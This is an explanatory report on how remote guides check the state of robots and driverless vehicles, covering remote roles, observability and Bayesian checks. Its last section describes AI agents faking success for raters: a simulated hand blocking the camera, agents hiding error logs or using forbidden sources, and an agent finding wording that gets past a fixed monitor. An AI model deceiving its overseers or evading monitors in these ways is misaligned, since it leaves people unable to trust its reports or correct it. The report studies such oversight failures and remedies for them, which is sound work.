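# Remote human guidance of robots and vehicles: what a person who cannot see the machine's state can and cannot check

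## What reaches a remote guide, and what counts as a check

Many robots and driverless vehicles rely on a person somewhere else. When the machine meets a situation its software cannot resolve, it sends a question over a wireless link, and the person answers, gives directions or takes over the controls. For example, a robot lost in a large house might have a vague goal, such as finding a room with a carpet, and a chat line to a guide who knows the building well but doesn't know where the robot is. In *DialNav*, Han, Min and colleagues (2025) built a research task around this situation. They gathered examples by having pairs of people play the robot and the guide inside photorealistic scans of real buildings. In one conversation, the person playing the robot describes a room with a huge bed, purple bedding and a light green sofa, and guesses that it is on the second floor. The guide checks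 this by asking whether the roof slopes and whether there are trees outside the window. The other player answers yes to both, and the guide replies that the room is on the third floor and gives directions from there.

In this report, an *agent* is the AI system that moves, whether robot or vehicle, and a *remote guide* is whoever directs or advises it from a distance. The *state* is whatever is true and matters for the task: where the agent is, what condition it is in, what surrounds it and what it has done so far. An *observation* is anything about the state that reaches the guide, such as a video frame, a sensor reading or a line of text. A *report* is an observation in which the agent asserts something, such as "I am on the second floor" or "task complete". In the conversation above, a single message contained a wrong report about the floor and a correct one about the sofa.

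A robot's report of its position can be false even when the link has no fault, because the robot estimates that position from its sensors and a map. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a robot starting from a known charging station has a good first guess, while one starting with almost no information must consider many possible positions across the map. It also describes the "kidnapped robot problem," in which someone moves a robot that had been tracking its position correctly and the software does not detect the move. The estimate is then grossly wrong, and until the software recovers, any message giving the robot's position will name the wrong place and look exactly like a correct one.

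### Four gaps

The guide does not know where the lost robot is. Han and colleagues give the guide the house layout, a list of rooms and the conversation, but not the path the robot has taken. Many earlier research tasks assumed a guide who knew everything, and Han and colleagues point out that such a guide could answer perfectly even if the request were only "help".

A guide who does know the location may still have only a partial view. In *SPOT* (2026), a study of people operating a humanoid robot, operators using a conventional onboard camera lost track of objects that left its narrow field of view and needed extra time to find them again. A viewpoint outside the robot kept the whole scene visible but made precise handling harder. In its advice on remote driving, the Law Commission (2023), which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives examples of information that video conveys poorly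 or not at all. A flat screen makes depth hard to judge. The driver cannot feel the slight changes in steering and braking that indicate ice or oil, cannot smell an engine fire, and may have no way to find out that the tyres are bald.

Information also reaches a remote guide late. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay between the company's robotaxis and its assistance staff at about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 35 miles an hour, a car covers about 2.3 metres in the shorter interval and 3.9 in the longer. About half of transmissions take longer than these medians, which cover only one direction. The Law Commission adds that an uneven delay can harm driving more than a constant one, presumably because people can learn to allow for a constant lag. A person who has to intervene also needs time to drop the previous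 task and grasp the scene, as the vehicle-safety researcher Koopman points out in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*.

Finally, the guide may not know what the agent's software treats as true, or what the agent will do next. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent its remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" From a prompt like that alone, a guide can tell which point the software could not settle, but not what else it has concluded about the scene or how the car will move after a yes or a no.

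Closing one of these gaps leaves the others open. In the Austin case, the car had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, but it drove past after the assistant answered "No", according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. Exact coordinates would not have corrected that answer. *Lessons from the Field* (2026), an account of a robot deployment in an emergency at an industrial plant, has a milder example. Mapping software can now locate a robot to within a centimetre, but the operators relied on a member of the plant's crisis team to identify the reactor in the camera images.

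A clear view can also lack the information a guide needs. One player in the *DialNav* conversations stood among rooms that all looked the same, so even a perfect picture of the room would have been little help to the guide. The player's message also gave the number on the door, 321, which the guide could use as a starting point. Even a person standing beside a robot, with a full view and no delay, cannot see which way it plans to turn.

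The gaps affect one another, though. The Law Commission notes that more complex displays can overwhelm the driver with information and put greater demands on the network, so widening the view may lengthen the delay. At the industrial plant, the operators could receive data from added sensors only over a stable link. Without one, they would have had only the robot's basic interfaces.

### Who decides, who acts and who can stop the machine

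What a guide needs to check depends on the job. Writers on driverless vehicles usually distinguish remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving. Many of the definitions derive from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) reviewed the competing vocabularies and proposed a single test for telling assistance from driving.

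Monitoring means watching the data that a vehicle sends while the software on board decides and acts. Whether the watcher can stop the vehicle depends on what controls the desk has. Among the remote roles that Shi and colleagues quote from J3016, monitoring has no separate definition, and they do not add one. They argue that people monitor effectively only when they know what they are watching for, so they treat monitoring as part of the other two roles. But the Law Commission (2023), in the overview published with its advice, counts anyone who monitors with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention as a driver, even before that person touches a control. During the consultation, the British developer Oxbotica raised the awkward case of an operator who has no driving controls but whose job is to flag obstacles that the software has missed.

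J3016 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" to a driverless vehicle whose automated driving system has met a situation it cannot manage. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares it to phoning a friend. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The assistant answers a factual question or proposes a path, and the software does the driving. According to Waymo, the software also decides whether to use the advice. German law, as Shi and colleagues describe it, requires the vehicle to verify a proposed manoeuvre and allows it to refuse one that might endanger someone.

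Both the software and a remote person may be able to stop the vehicle. The software can do so unprompted, and a German "technical supervisor" can deactivate the vehicle from a distance. The British standards body is stricter and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance (BSI, 2023). By that wording, an assistant who triggers an emergency stop to avoid a crash is no longer providing remote assistance.

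It is unclear how well the vehicle's veto protects against bad advice. Sometimes the advice is that an object the software has detected is harmless. Shi and colleagues observe that if the software accepts this, it may ignore the object, and the vehicle's collision avoidance may suffer. They conclude that an assistant who sends a vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for must keep watching it. The American robotaxi companies all maintain that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that the school bus case casts doubt on this.

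In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including steering, braking and acceleration. That person can stop the vehicle for as long as the link holds. If the link fails, an onboard system has to bring the vehicle to what J3016 calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a remote operator steps in because the vehicle has reached a construction site that its software cannot handle. If the link then drops, the operator cannot stop the vehicle, and the software may not be able to stop it properly either. The paper proposes permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out an adequate stop by itself, using either its automated driving system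 or a separate system dedicated to stopping. Simply braking in a straight line may not be adequate. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found that this could be unsafe on a city street with another car behind.

Shi and colleagues divide the vehicle's software into sensing, planning and acting, and classify a person's role by where their input enters it. Input to sensing or planning is assistance, while input that goes directly to the controllers or actuators is driving. The equipment on the desk therefore doesn't show which role a person has. Someone with a steering wheel and pedals could be assisting, if the vehicle treats a turn of the wheel only as a sign that a dark patch ahead is a real obstacle. The distinction is not always clear. The research organisation TRL told the Law Commission that "advising" a vehicle to stop would look very similar to braking if the vehicle's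 only manoeuvre were an emergency stop. One company can also have people in different roles. At Waymo, only a US-based event response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

A remote driver can check each command by watching its effect on the screen, after a slight delay. A remote assistant sends advice and may never see what the vehicle did with it. Waymo's assistants, for example, do not continuously monitor the cars.

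### What counts as a check

A *check* is a comparison whose result would probably differ if the claim were false. Suppose a friend phones to say she has arrived at the right house. Asking her what number is on the door is a check if the person asking knows the number and has not already told her. Asking whether she is sure is not a check, because a friend at the wrong house would also say yes.

So the guide needs some knowledge that does not come from the claim itself. The *DialNav* guide has the layout of the house, and without it the guide could not have checked anything by asking about the sloping roof. The answer also has to distinguish between the possibilities that are still open. In another of the conversations, the agent reported a greyish blue fireplace, and the guide replied that several rooms had one. A long white couch, five small chairs and a bed in the corner then identified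 the room. The fireplace had ruled out most of the house, which made it a good check on whether the agent was in one of the rooms with a fireplace, but it could not show which one.

The definition includes "probably" to allow for bad luck and error, and probability theory can make the term exact. Bad luck could mean, for example, that two floors both have sloping roofs. Errors can repeat because an answer to a question is also a report, and a camera or vision program that misread the room once may misread it again. Wording also matters. If the agent tends to agree with whatever the guide suggests, "Do you see a black car?" is a weaker check than "What do you see through the window?"

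A guide may want to verify five kinds of claim, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | A report that asserts it | An observation that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent is | "I am on the second floor" | A feature that the guide knows only one floor has |
| What surrounds it | "The object ahead is an empty bag" | Video of the object shifting in the wind |
| Whether it understood | "Understood" | The planned route, on a map, before the agent moves |
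| Whether it obeyed | "I am in the hallway" | A landmark visible only from the correct hallway |
| Whether the task is done | "Task complete" | A view of the result that would expose a failure |

Understanding and obedience have separate rows because an agent can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. Later in the conversation about the sloping roof, the guide sends the agent to a hallway beside a big wooden table. The agent reports that it is there and can see a pool. The guide asks about a black car outside the window, and the agent finds that it had been in a different hallway. Its report was sincere but wrong, and a guide who accepted it would have based the next direction on the wrong location.

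For the last row, Han and colleagues gave players a button to press when they believe the agent has reached the goal. The software has the right answer and shows a message if the guess is wrong. In ordinary use there may be no stored answer, and the guide then has to rely on the agent's report and whatever the cameras show.

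## Theory: working out the agent's state from its reports

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, has an exact test for whether messages can ever reveal a machine's state. Assuming no noise, delay or deceit, a system is *observable* if no two different states could produce identical messages forever. If two states could, a guide who has only the messages cannot tell them apart.

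Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, defined a system as not completely observable if its state variables can be regrouped so that one group affects neither the outputs nor the rest of the state. Gilbert (1963) noted that such a system has modes of behaviour that nobody can find by measuring the available outputs.

### Position and speed

A robot rolling along a corridor at constant speed has a state made up of two numbers, its distance from the near end and its speed. It sends one message a second. If each message contains only the speed, a robot that starts 2 metres along and moves at 1 metre per second sends 1, 1, 1, and so does a robot that starts at 12 metres and moves at the same speed. The guide can add up the speeds to work out how far the robot has gone, but not where it started. If each message contains only the position, the two robots send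 2, 3, 4 and 12, 13, 14. The guide can then read the position directly and get the speed from the difference between two consecutive messages.

The *observability matrix* gives a way to calculate this. It is built from a matrix A, which multiplies the current state to give the next one, and a row C, which picks out what the robot transmits. In the corridor, the new position is the old position plus the speed, and the speed stays the same, so A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). For a state of two numbers, the observability matrix has the rows C and C times A. Each row shows how one message depends on the starting position and speed. The *rank* is the number of rows that carry separate information, and the guide can recover the whole starting state only if the rank equals the number of unknowns.

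| What the robot transmits | C | C times A | Rank | What the guide can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | Speed only |
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | Position and speed |
| Position plus speed, as one number | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 2 | Position and speed |

When the robot reports only its speed, the two rows are identical, and both have a zero in the column for starting position. In the bottom case, the robot that starts at 2 metres sends 3 and then 4. The difference, 1, is its speed, and subtracting 1 from 3 gives its starting position. So a guide can sometimes recover a quantity that no message states. Yadav, in *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design*, works through the same three cases in continuous time and gets the same ranks.

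With a rank of 1, waiting for more messages does not help. Lall's *Observability and state estimation* shows that if the first n messages from a linear system with n state variables do not settle its starting state, no later message will. The guide therefore learns no more about the starting state from an hour of speed messages than from the first two. Sending commands does not help either, as long as the system is linear, because the guide already knows what each command does and can only subtract its effect. If the guide told both robots to speed up to 2 metres per second, both would send 2, 2, 2.

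A person can change part of a system's state without being able to observe it. Kalman's example is an electrical circuit with a matched coil and capacitor. The applied voltage changes the sum of the magnetic flux in the coil and the charge on the capacitor. The only output is the current into the circuit. After subtracting the known effect of the voltage, the current depends only on the difference between the flux and the charge, so the person cannot work out the sum from it.

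Real robots have blind spots of this kind. *Contact-Aided Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering for Robot State Estimation* (2019) analyses a filter, a program that keeps updating its estimate of a legged robot's state. The robot's absolute position and heading are not observable. The robot can use gravity to tell which way is down, but turning the robot and its surroundings together about the vertical would not change any of its readings.

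When the system is not linear, moving can help reveal its state. *Accurate position tracking with a single UWB anchor* (2020) considers a robot that measures its distance from one fixed radio beacon. A robot standing still could be anywhere on a circle around the beacon, even if it knows which way it is facing. Once it moves at a known velocity, the way the distance changes depends on where on the circle it started, unless it drives straight towards or away from the beacon. A person guiding the robot can therefore learn about its position by telling it to move. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses the term *active localization* for a robot choosing its movements to find out where it is, for instance by going to a spot where it can tell two similar parts of the map apart.

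The rank of 2 in the corridor also depends on the position messages being accurate. If they are wrong by a fixed amount that the guide doesn't know, that offset is a third unknown. The rank is still 2, but working out three unknowns requires a rank of 3. For example, a robot at 2 metres whose messages are 10 metres too high sends the same messages as a robot at 12 metres whose messages are correct. The textbook recommends adding such an offset to the state so that the software can estimate it, but here the software would need more than the position messages to do so. One sighting of a door whose position the guide knows would be enough.

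### Twenty places and a white bed

Observability is a yes-or-no property that assumes perfect messages. Someone guiding a lost robot gets imperfect ones and needs to know how much each should change their estimate of where the robot is. The usual method is to assign a probability to every place the robot might be. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011) bases the initial probabilities on whatever is known about the starting position, then updates them using the probability of each sensor reading at each place. Kalman filters, which keep one best guess and a margin of error, typically need a known starting point and cannot find the robot again after losing it.

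By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each place is its old probability times the probability of receiving this message from there, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

A robot could be in any of 20 places in a building, all equally likely, so each place starts with a probability of 0.05. The robot sends "a bedroom with a white bed", and the guide's map shows four such bedrooms. Suppose the robot would send that description with probability 0.9 if it were in one of the four, and with probability 0.05 if it were in any of the other 16 places, perhaps after mistaking a sofa under a dust sheet for a bed. Each of the four bedrooms then gets 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and each of the other places gets 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The 20 results add up to 0.22, the overall chance of receiving the message. Dividing each result by 0.22 gives a probability of about 0.20 for each white-bed bedroom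 and about 0.01 for each of the other places.

Together the four bedrooms now have 82 percent of the probability. The robot is nearly as likely to be somewhere among the other 16 places, which share the remaining 18 percent, as in any particular white-bed bedroom. This is easy to forget because none of the 16 looks worth considering by itself.

Next, the guide asks whether the window faces the garden. According to the map, it does in two of the four bedrooms and in eight of the other 16 places. If the answer is certain to be right, it eliminates half the places and doubles the probability of the rest, so two bedrooms are left at about 0.41 each. The chance that the robot is outside the four bedrooms is still 18 percent, because the question did not test whether it was in a white-bed bedroom, but that 18 percent is now spread over eight places instead of 16. If the answer is right only nine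 times in ten, the two favoured bedrooms end at about 0.37 each, and the other two keep about 0.04 each.

### Asking again or giving directions

Whether the guide should ask a question depends on what they would do with the answer. Suppose every place needs different directions, wrong directions waste ten minutes, and each question takes two and a half minutes and gets a correct answer. The guide gives directions for the place where the robot is most likely to be.

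| Halving questions asked first | Chance that the directions are right | Expected minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| One | 0.41 | 8.4 |
| Two | 0.82 | 6.8 |

A question is worth asking if it takes less time than it saves on average, which is the rise in the chance of being right multiplied by the time lost by being wrong. The garden question raises that chance by 0.20, which saves about two minutes, slightly less than the question takes. A second question that separates the two remaining bedrooms raises it by another 0.41, which saves about four minutes. A guide who thought only one question ahead would therefore send the robot off at once and do worse, on average, than a guide who planned to ask both. After the second question the guide should stop asking, because even perfect knowledge could remove only the remaining 18 percent chance of error, which would save less than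 two minutes.

Whether the guide should ask first depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. If wrong directions would waste only three minutes, the guide should give directions immediately. If all four bedrooms open onto the same hallway, "go out into the hallway" is right for all of them, and the garden question can wait or may never be needed. If a vehicle's wrong move could injure someone, almost any useful question is worth the delay, although a vehicle waiting in a traffic lane for the answer may also be a danger.

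### The strength of a check

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong a check is. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation was equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's confidence in the claim. After the observation, the odds that the claim is true are the previous odds multiplied by the ratio.

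The description is 18 times as likely if the robot is in a white-bed bedroom as if it is not (0.9 / 0.05). The odds before the description were 4 to 16, or 0.25. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4.5, which is a probability of 82 percent, as before.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* has an example that reaches the same figure from a different starting point. A robot is initially 75 percent sure that it is in room A rather than room B. It takes a picture whose features have a probability of 3/4 in room A and 1/2 in room B. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, which raises the odds of room A from 3 to 4.5, or about 82 percent. A person given only the 82 percent can't tell whether the robot started out doubtful and made a strong check or started out confident and made a weak one.

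The ratio also depends on the claim. The white-bed message has a ratio of about 4.9 for the claim that the robot is in a particular white-bed bedroom, such as bedroom 3, because a robot in any of the other three would probably have sent the same words. The ratio is exactly 1 for choosing between bedrooms 3 and 4.

### Repeated and independent confirmation

Suppose the robot has concluded that it is in bedroom 3, and the guide, who is 80 percent sure that it is, asks it to confirm. Because the robot answers from its own conclusion, it might say yes with probability 0.99 if the conclusion is right and 0.98 if it is wrong, a ratio of about 1.01. A yes should therefore make the guide only 80.2 percent sure. Asking ten times would add less than ten times that small gain, because every answer comes from the same conclusion. A report of the number on the door, with a ratio of 18, would take the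 guide from 80 percent to nearly 99.

The mistake is easier to make when a repeated message looks like new evidence. After the white-bed message, the guide might tell the robot to look again, and the robot might again report a white bed. If the guide counts this as a second check with a ratio of 18, the odds rise from 4.5 to 81, or about 99 percent. But if the same camera and software would always give the same result in the same place, the repeat was certain whether or not the bed was real. Its ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 82 percent. In an intermediate case, the software repeats its earlier result half the time and makes a fresh attempt the other half. The ratio is then about 1.8, and the guide should be 89 percent sure.

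A different sensor with the same error rates could justify the full 99 percent, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the camera's. This condition is called *conditional independence*, and it means that someone who already knew the true state would learn nothing more about one reading from the other. The textbook's example is a robot with a distance counter on each of two wheels. The two counts rise together because the robot is moving, but given the true distance, an error in one does not help to predict an error in the other. Frequent agreement between two sources is therefore no cause for suspicion in itself, but the guide needs to know whether they would be wrong together.

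To a remote operator, a dot on a map, a message that reads "I am in the kitchen" and a route drawn from the kitchen door may look like three pieces of evidence, but all of them may come from one position estimate. The textbook says sources can also be linked because they sit on the same moving body, rely on the same map, or already include each other's measurements. Software that treats linked sources as independent overstates the certainty of its estimates.

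One cautious remedy is *covariance intersection*, a way to combine estimates when nobody knows how closely their errors are linked. Suppose two position readings each have a typical error of 2 metres. Combining them as independent readings reduces the typical error to 1.4 metres. Covariance intersection leaves it at 2 metres, which is right if one reading copies the other but too high if they are independent. A human guide who suspects that two messages share a source can do much the same by counting them as one.

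### Error, poor description and deliberate misreport

A message can give the guide the wrong idea of the agent's state for different reasons, and asking another question helps with some of them more than others.

In an honest error, the agent's own belief is false. Asking about that belief again won't expose the error, but asking about something new can, if the answer depends on where the agent really is. The question about the black car outside the window in the *DialNav* conversation worked this way. It would have failed with an agent that answered from its map, because an agent that wrongly believes it is in bedroom 3 and looks up that room will correctly describe bedroom 3's curtains, window and view.

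An agent can give a poor description even when its beliefs are correct. "I am in a bedroom" may be true and still fit half the building. Asking the agent another question usually helps, and even repeating the same question may produce a more useful detail. Differences in vocabulary are harder to resolve this way. If the agent calls every pale bed white, the guide may search the wrong rooms, and a second message about the white bed will make the guide more confident in the mistake. It would be better to ask the agent to compare the bed with the wall or to send the picture.

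A deliberate misreport is the hardest to expose by conversation. Suppose an agent has the same map as the guide and wants the guide to believe that it is in bedroom 3. It can answer every question that the map covers as an agent in bedroom 3 would. Each reply then has a ratio of 1, however many questions the guide asks and however well they are chosen. As with the two robots in the corridor, the messages are identical, but here the agent makes them identical on purpose. Questioning can still catch a liar who contradicts an earlier answer or does not know a fact that the guide knows, such as which light in the building has just gone out. Otherwise the guide needs evidence that the agent does not control, such as a camera in the hallway or a person at the door. The probabilities above leave out whether an agent has any reason to mislead, which depends on its goals and on how people reward it.

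### What the guide has to know already

All the figures for the white bed assume that the robot is in one of the 20 places. If it is in the building next door, the calculation still divides all the probability among those 20, and the four bedrooms still get 82 percent. When localization software matches a sighting to the landmarks on its map, it can guard against a related problem by keeping the option "no known landmark" and setting aside sightings too far from anything the map predicts. A guide could likewise keep a twenty-first possibility for "somewhere else". Its starting probability must be above zero, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

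The map must also describe the beds correctly. If someone changed the sheets this morning, the guide's best evidence may point to the wrong room. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* mostly treats the map as given and largely unchanging, though it acknowledges that doors close and furniture moves.

The probabilities 0.9 and 0.05 are also assumptions, and the smaller one matters more. If a robot in any of the other 16 places sent the white-bed description with probability 0.2, the chance that the agent is in one of the four bedrooms would be only 53 percent. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.7 instead would leave that chance at 78 percent. The strength of the check therefore depends heavily on how often the agent reports a white bed where there is none. The guide cannot learn this from a single conversation, because it requires comparing many of the agent's reports with what was actually there.

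The example treats the robot as standing still, whereas localization software shifts and spreads its belief to allow for movement, then corrects it with the next reading, and repeats the two steps. The software has to apply each reading to the moment the sensor took it. The textbook describes a radar measurement that arrives 30 milliseconds late and biases the estimate if the software treats it as current. A guide who reads an old message about a white bed has the same problem with a longer delay. The message places the robot in the bedroom at the time it was sent. If the robot has been moving since, the guide has to allow for the rooms it could have reached before using the answer to the next question.

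The Bayesian calculation assumes a guide who multiplies probabilities correctly, remembers the unlikely locations and never counts the same evidence twice. Experiments with people and AI models as guides measure how far their guesses fall from the agent's true location. Those guesses can be judged against the Bayesian answer because, if the assumed probabilities are right, no guide with the same map and messages can do better on average.

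## Theory: feedback and deference when the person sees less than the agent

An agent can mislead people without intending to. If people reward whatever looks like success on a screen, training may teach the agent to make its work look successful.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. Their software used these choices to build a model of what the person wanted, and the robot then practised until it scored well on that model. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgments, which took less than an hour of the person's time. Another, which was supposed to grasp an object, put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers fixed the problem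 by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

From that camera angle, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so the picture had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio may well have been higher before training, because a hand moving at random has no particular tendency to stop where it only appears to hold the object. Training on the raters' choices favours those positions, so a check that worked on an early version of an agent may not still work once the agent has trained on the results.

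The hand existed only in simulation. Later researchers formalized the problem mathematically. Their main results are theorems, sometimes accompanied by small computer experiments, and none tested the results on a physical robot.

### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when raters see only part of what an agent does. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the robot hand, which AI companies now use widely to train language models. In their model, the agent passes through a sequence of states, s, and the rater receives only the observations, O(s). The rater's *belief*, B, assigns a probability to each sequence that might lie behind those observations. Every sequence also has a *return*, G, which is its true value to the rater. Since the rater doesn't know which sequence took place,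 they judge by the average return of the sequences they think possible:

G_obs(s) = the sum, over every possible sequence s′, of B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J_obs is the apparent return, G_obs, averaged over everything a policy leads to, and J is the same average for the true return. Ordinary training treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it maximizes J_obs even though the person wants J maximized.

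Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of mistake. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. They then define two faults that a policy can have in comparison with a better one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
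- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J. The agent gives up real value to show the rater how well it is doing. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Neither definition mentions intent. A robot hand that has no concept of a camera can still show deceptive inflation.

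Their Theorem 4.5 gives conditions under which these faults must appear. It assumes that a given state always produces the same observation and that training finds a policy with the highest possible J_obs. If this policy is not truly the best, and a truly best policy does not have the highest J_obs, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. This is because, for any policy, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Replacing the truly best policy with the trained one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall.

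The theorem doesn't establish how often training goes wrong in this way. A rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no mistake on average, even without observing anything. Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, and they exclude agents that tell the person how things went, so the theorem doesn't cover a false claim of "task complete".

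### A blocked camera

Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. If a robot attempts its task in full view, it succeeds with probability q and the rater always scores it correctly, so its average score is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. If it blocks the camera, it always fails, but a rater who sees only the blocked view thinks it succeeded with probability p and gives it a score of 2p − 1. The robot therefore scores higher on average by blocking the camera whenever p is greater than q.

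If q is 0.6 and p is 0.7, an open attempt earns 0.2 and blocking earns 0.4, although blocking is really worth −1. A robot that learns to block raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.4, which is deceptive inflation. The incentive to block is strongest for a beginner. With p at 0.7, blocking earns more than an open attempt until the robot succeeds 70 percent of the time, and a robot that learns to block early may never get enough practice to reach that rate.

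If the person treats every blocked view as a failure, the agent has no incentive to block the view. This sets p to 0, so blocking scores −1, and an open attempt scores higher as long as it sometimes succeeds.

This rule can make the robot perform worse, though. Suppose the robot's best grip succeeds 90 percent of the time but hides the object from the camera.

| What the robot does | True average value | Score if the rater trusts a blocked view (p = 0.7) | Score if a blocked view counts as failure |
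|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task in full view | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Blocks the camera and fails | −1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Uses the better grip, which hides the object | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1 |

Under the strict rule, training favours the open attempt over the better grip, and the true average falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Giving up performance so that the rater can see what is happening is called overjustification. The trusting rater does no better, because they give the real grip and the fake one the same score, so training does not favour the real one. No way of scoring the blocked view can separate the two, but a second camera or a force sensor in the fingers could.

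The strict rule may be worth its drawbacks if a false success could hurt someone. A warehouse manager who loses only a little time on each dropped box might prefer to buy the second camera.

### Allowing for what the rater could see

Lang and colleagues propose changing how the software interprets the rater's choices, while leaving the rater's view as it is. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with the robot hand. If the software models the rater as believing that the hand was holding the ball, it can infer that the rater values holding the ball, and reward real grasps from then on. This works only if something in the system can distinguish a real grasp from a fake one. The agent in the mathematical model can do this because it sees the full state, but a physical robot that can't detect whether its fingers hold anything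 would need better sensors first.

Even with an exact model of the rater's beliefs, software may be unable to work out what the rater wants. Theorem 5.2 states that an unlimited number of comparisons determines the return of every sequence except for two kinds of change. The first adds the same constant to all returns, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The second, which Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*, is any change that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that always averages to zero under the rater's beliefs.

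In the camera example, the rater gives a blocked view 0.4, which is 0.7 times the value of a hidden success plus 0.3 times the value of a hidden failure. Values of +1 and −1 fit this score, but so do −0.2 and +1.8, and software that used the second pair would train the robot to fail when the camera is blocked. The software can rule out that pair by assuming that a success has the same value whether or not the camera sees it, since the open attempts already show that successes are worth +1 and failures −1. Lang and Forré develop this idea by describing events with *features*, such as "the object is in the hand", instead of whole sequences of states. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs after different observations cover, in a precise linear sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

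Lang and colleagues tried the remedy in toy environments, with a simulated rater and an agent installing software. The agent could hide error messages from the log the rater read, or fill the log with unwanted detail. In four test settings, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that allowed for the rater's limited view found it in three. In the fourth, ambiguity remained and the agent kept hiding errors. The theory had also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck.

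The main practical obstacle is that nobody has a full description of what a rater believes on seeing each possible video. An approximate description might be enough, because Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error about the beliefs leads to only a small error about the returns. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to build the approximation, but their paper is purely theoretical.

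### Giving a second AI the whole record

A different approach is to have another AI model examine what the rater did not see. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up a game between an agent and a *monitor*, with a fixed *verifier* that scores the monitor. The agent does a task and earns a reward that depends only on the visible outcome. The monitor reads the complete record of what the agent did and either accuses it of deception, quoting evidence, or clears it. The verifier gives the monitor a fixed score of c for a correct accusation, zero for a correct all-clear, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. When the verifier upholds an accusation, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the score. Both the agent and the monitor learn, and the monitor learns faster so that it can keep up with new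 forms of deception.

Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, every stable outcome of this game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The theorem requires that at least one of the truly best policies is honest, and that the expected penalty for any dishonest policy exceeds the extra overrating that the policy gains. If the robot in the camera example can only attempt the task openly or block the view, the theorem requires an average penalty above 1.4 for blocking, although any penalty above 0.2 would make the open attempt the better choice for the robot. A second theorem allows the verifier to make mistakes, as long as the error in its expected score is always less than half of c and the penalties remain large enough.

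They tested the method on small language models, of four and eight billion parameters, in three text-based tasks. In the first, the agent plays a professional with a hidden motive or an undisclosed mistake and must answer a user's questions about it. In the second, it answers factual questions with access to a source of correct answers that it is forbidden to use. In the third, it shops online, where two restricted shortcuts are available. The ranges below cover the three models they trained.

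| Measure | Ordinary training | With the trained monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play: deceptive answers | 31–93% | 6–9% |
| Factual questions: use of the forbidden source | nearly 100% | 0% |
| Shopping: success without the shortcuts | 0–2% | 67–86% |

A monitor with three billion parameters kept an eight-billion-parameter agent about as honest as one of the agent's own size did. Training the monitor mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues used a fixed monitor in the role-play, deception fell at first and then rose sharply, because the agent found wording that got past the monitor and the agent's training reinforced that wording.

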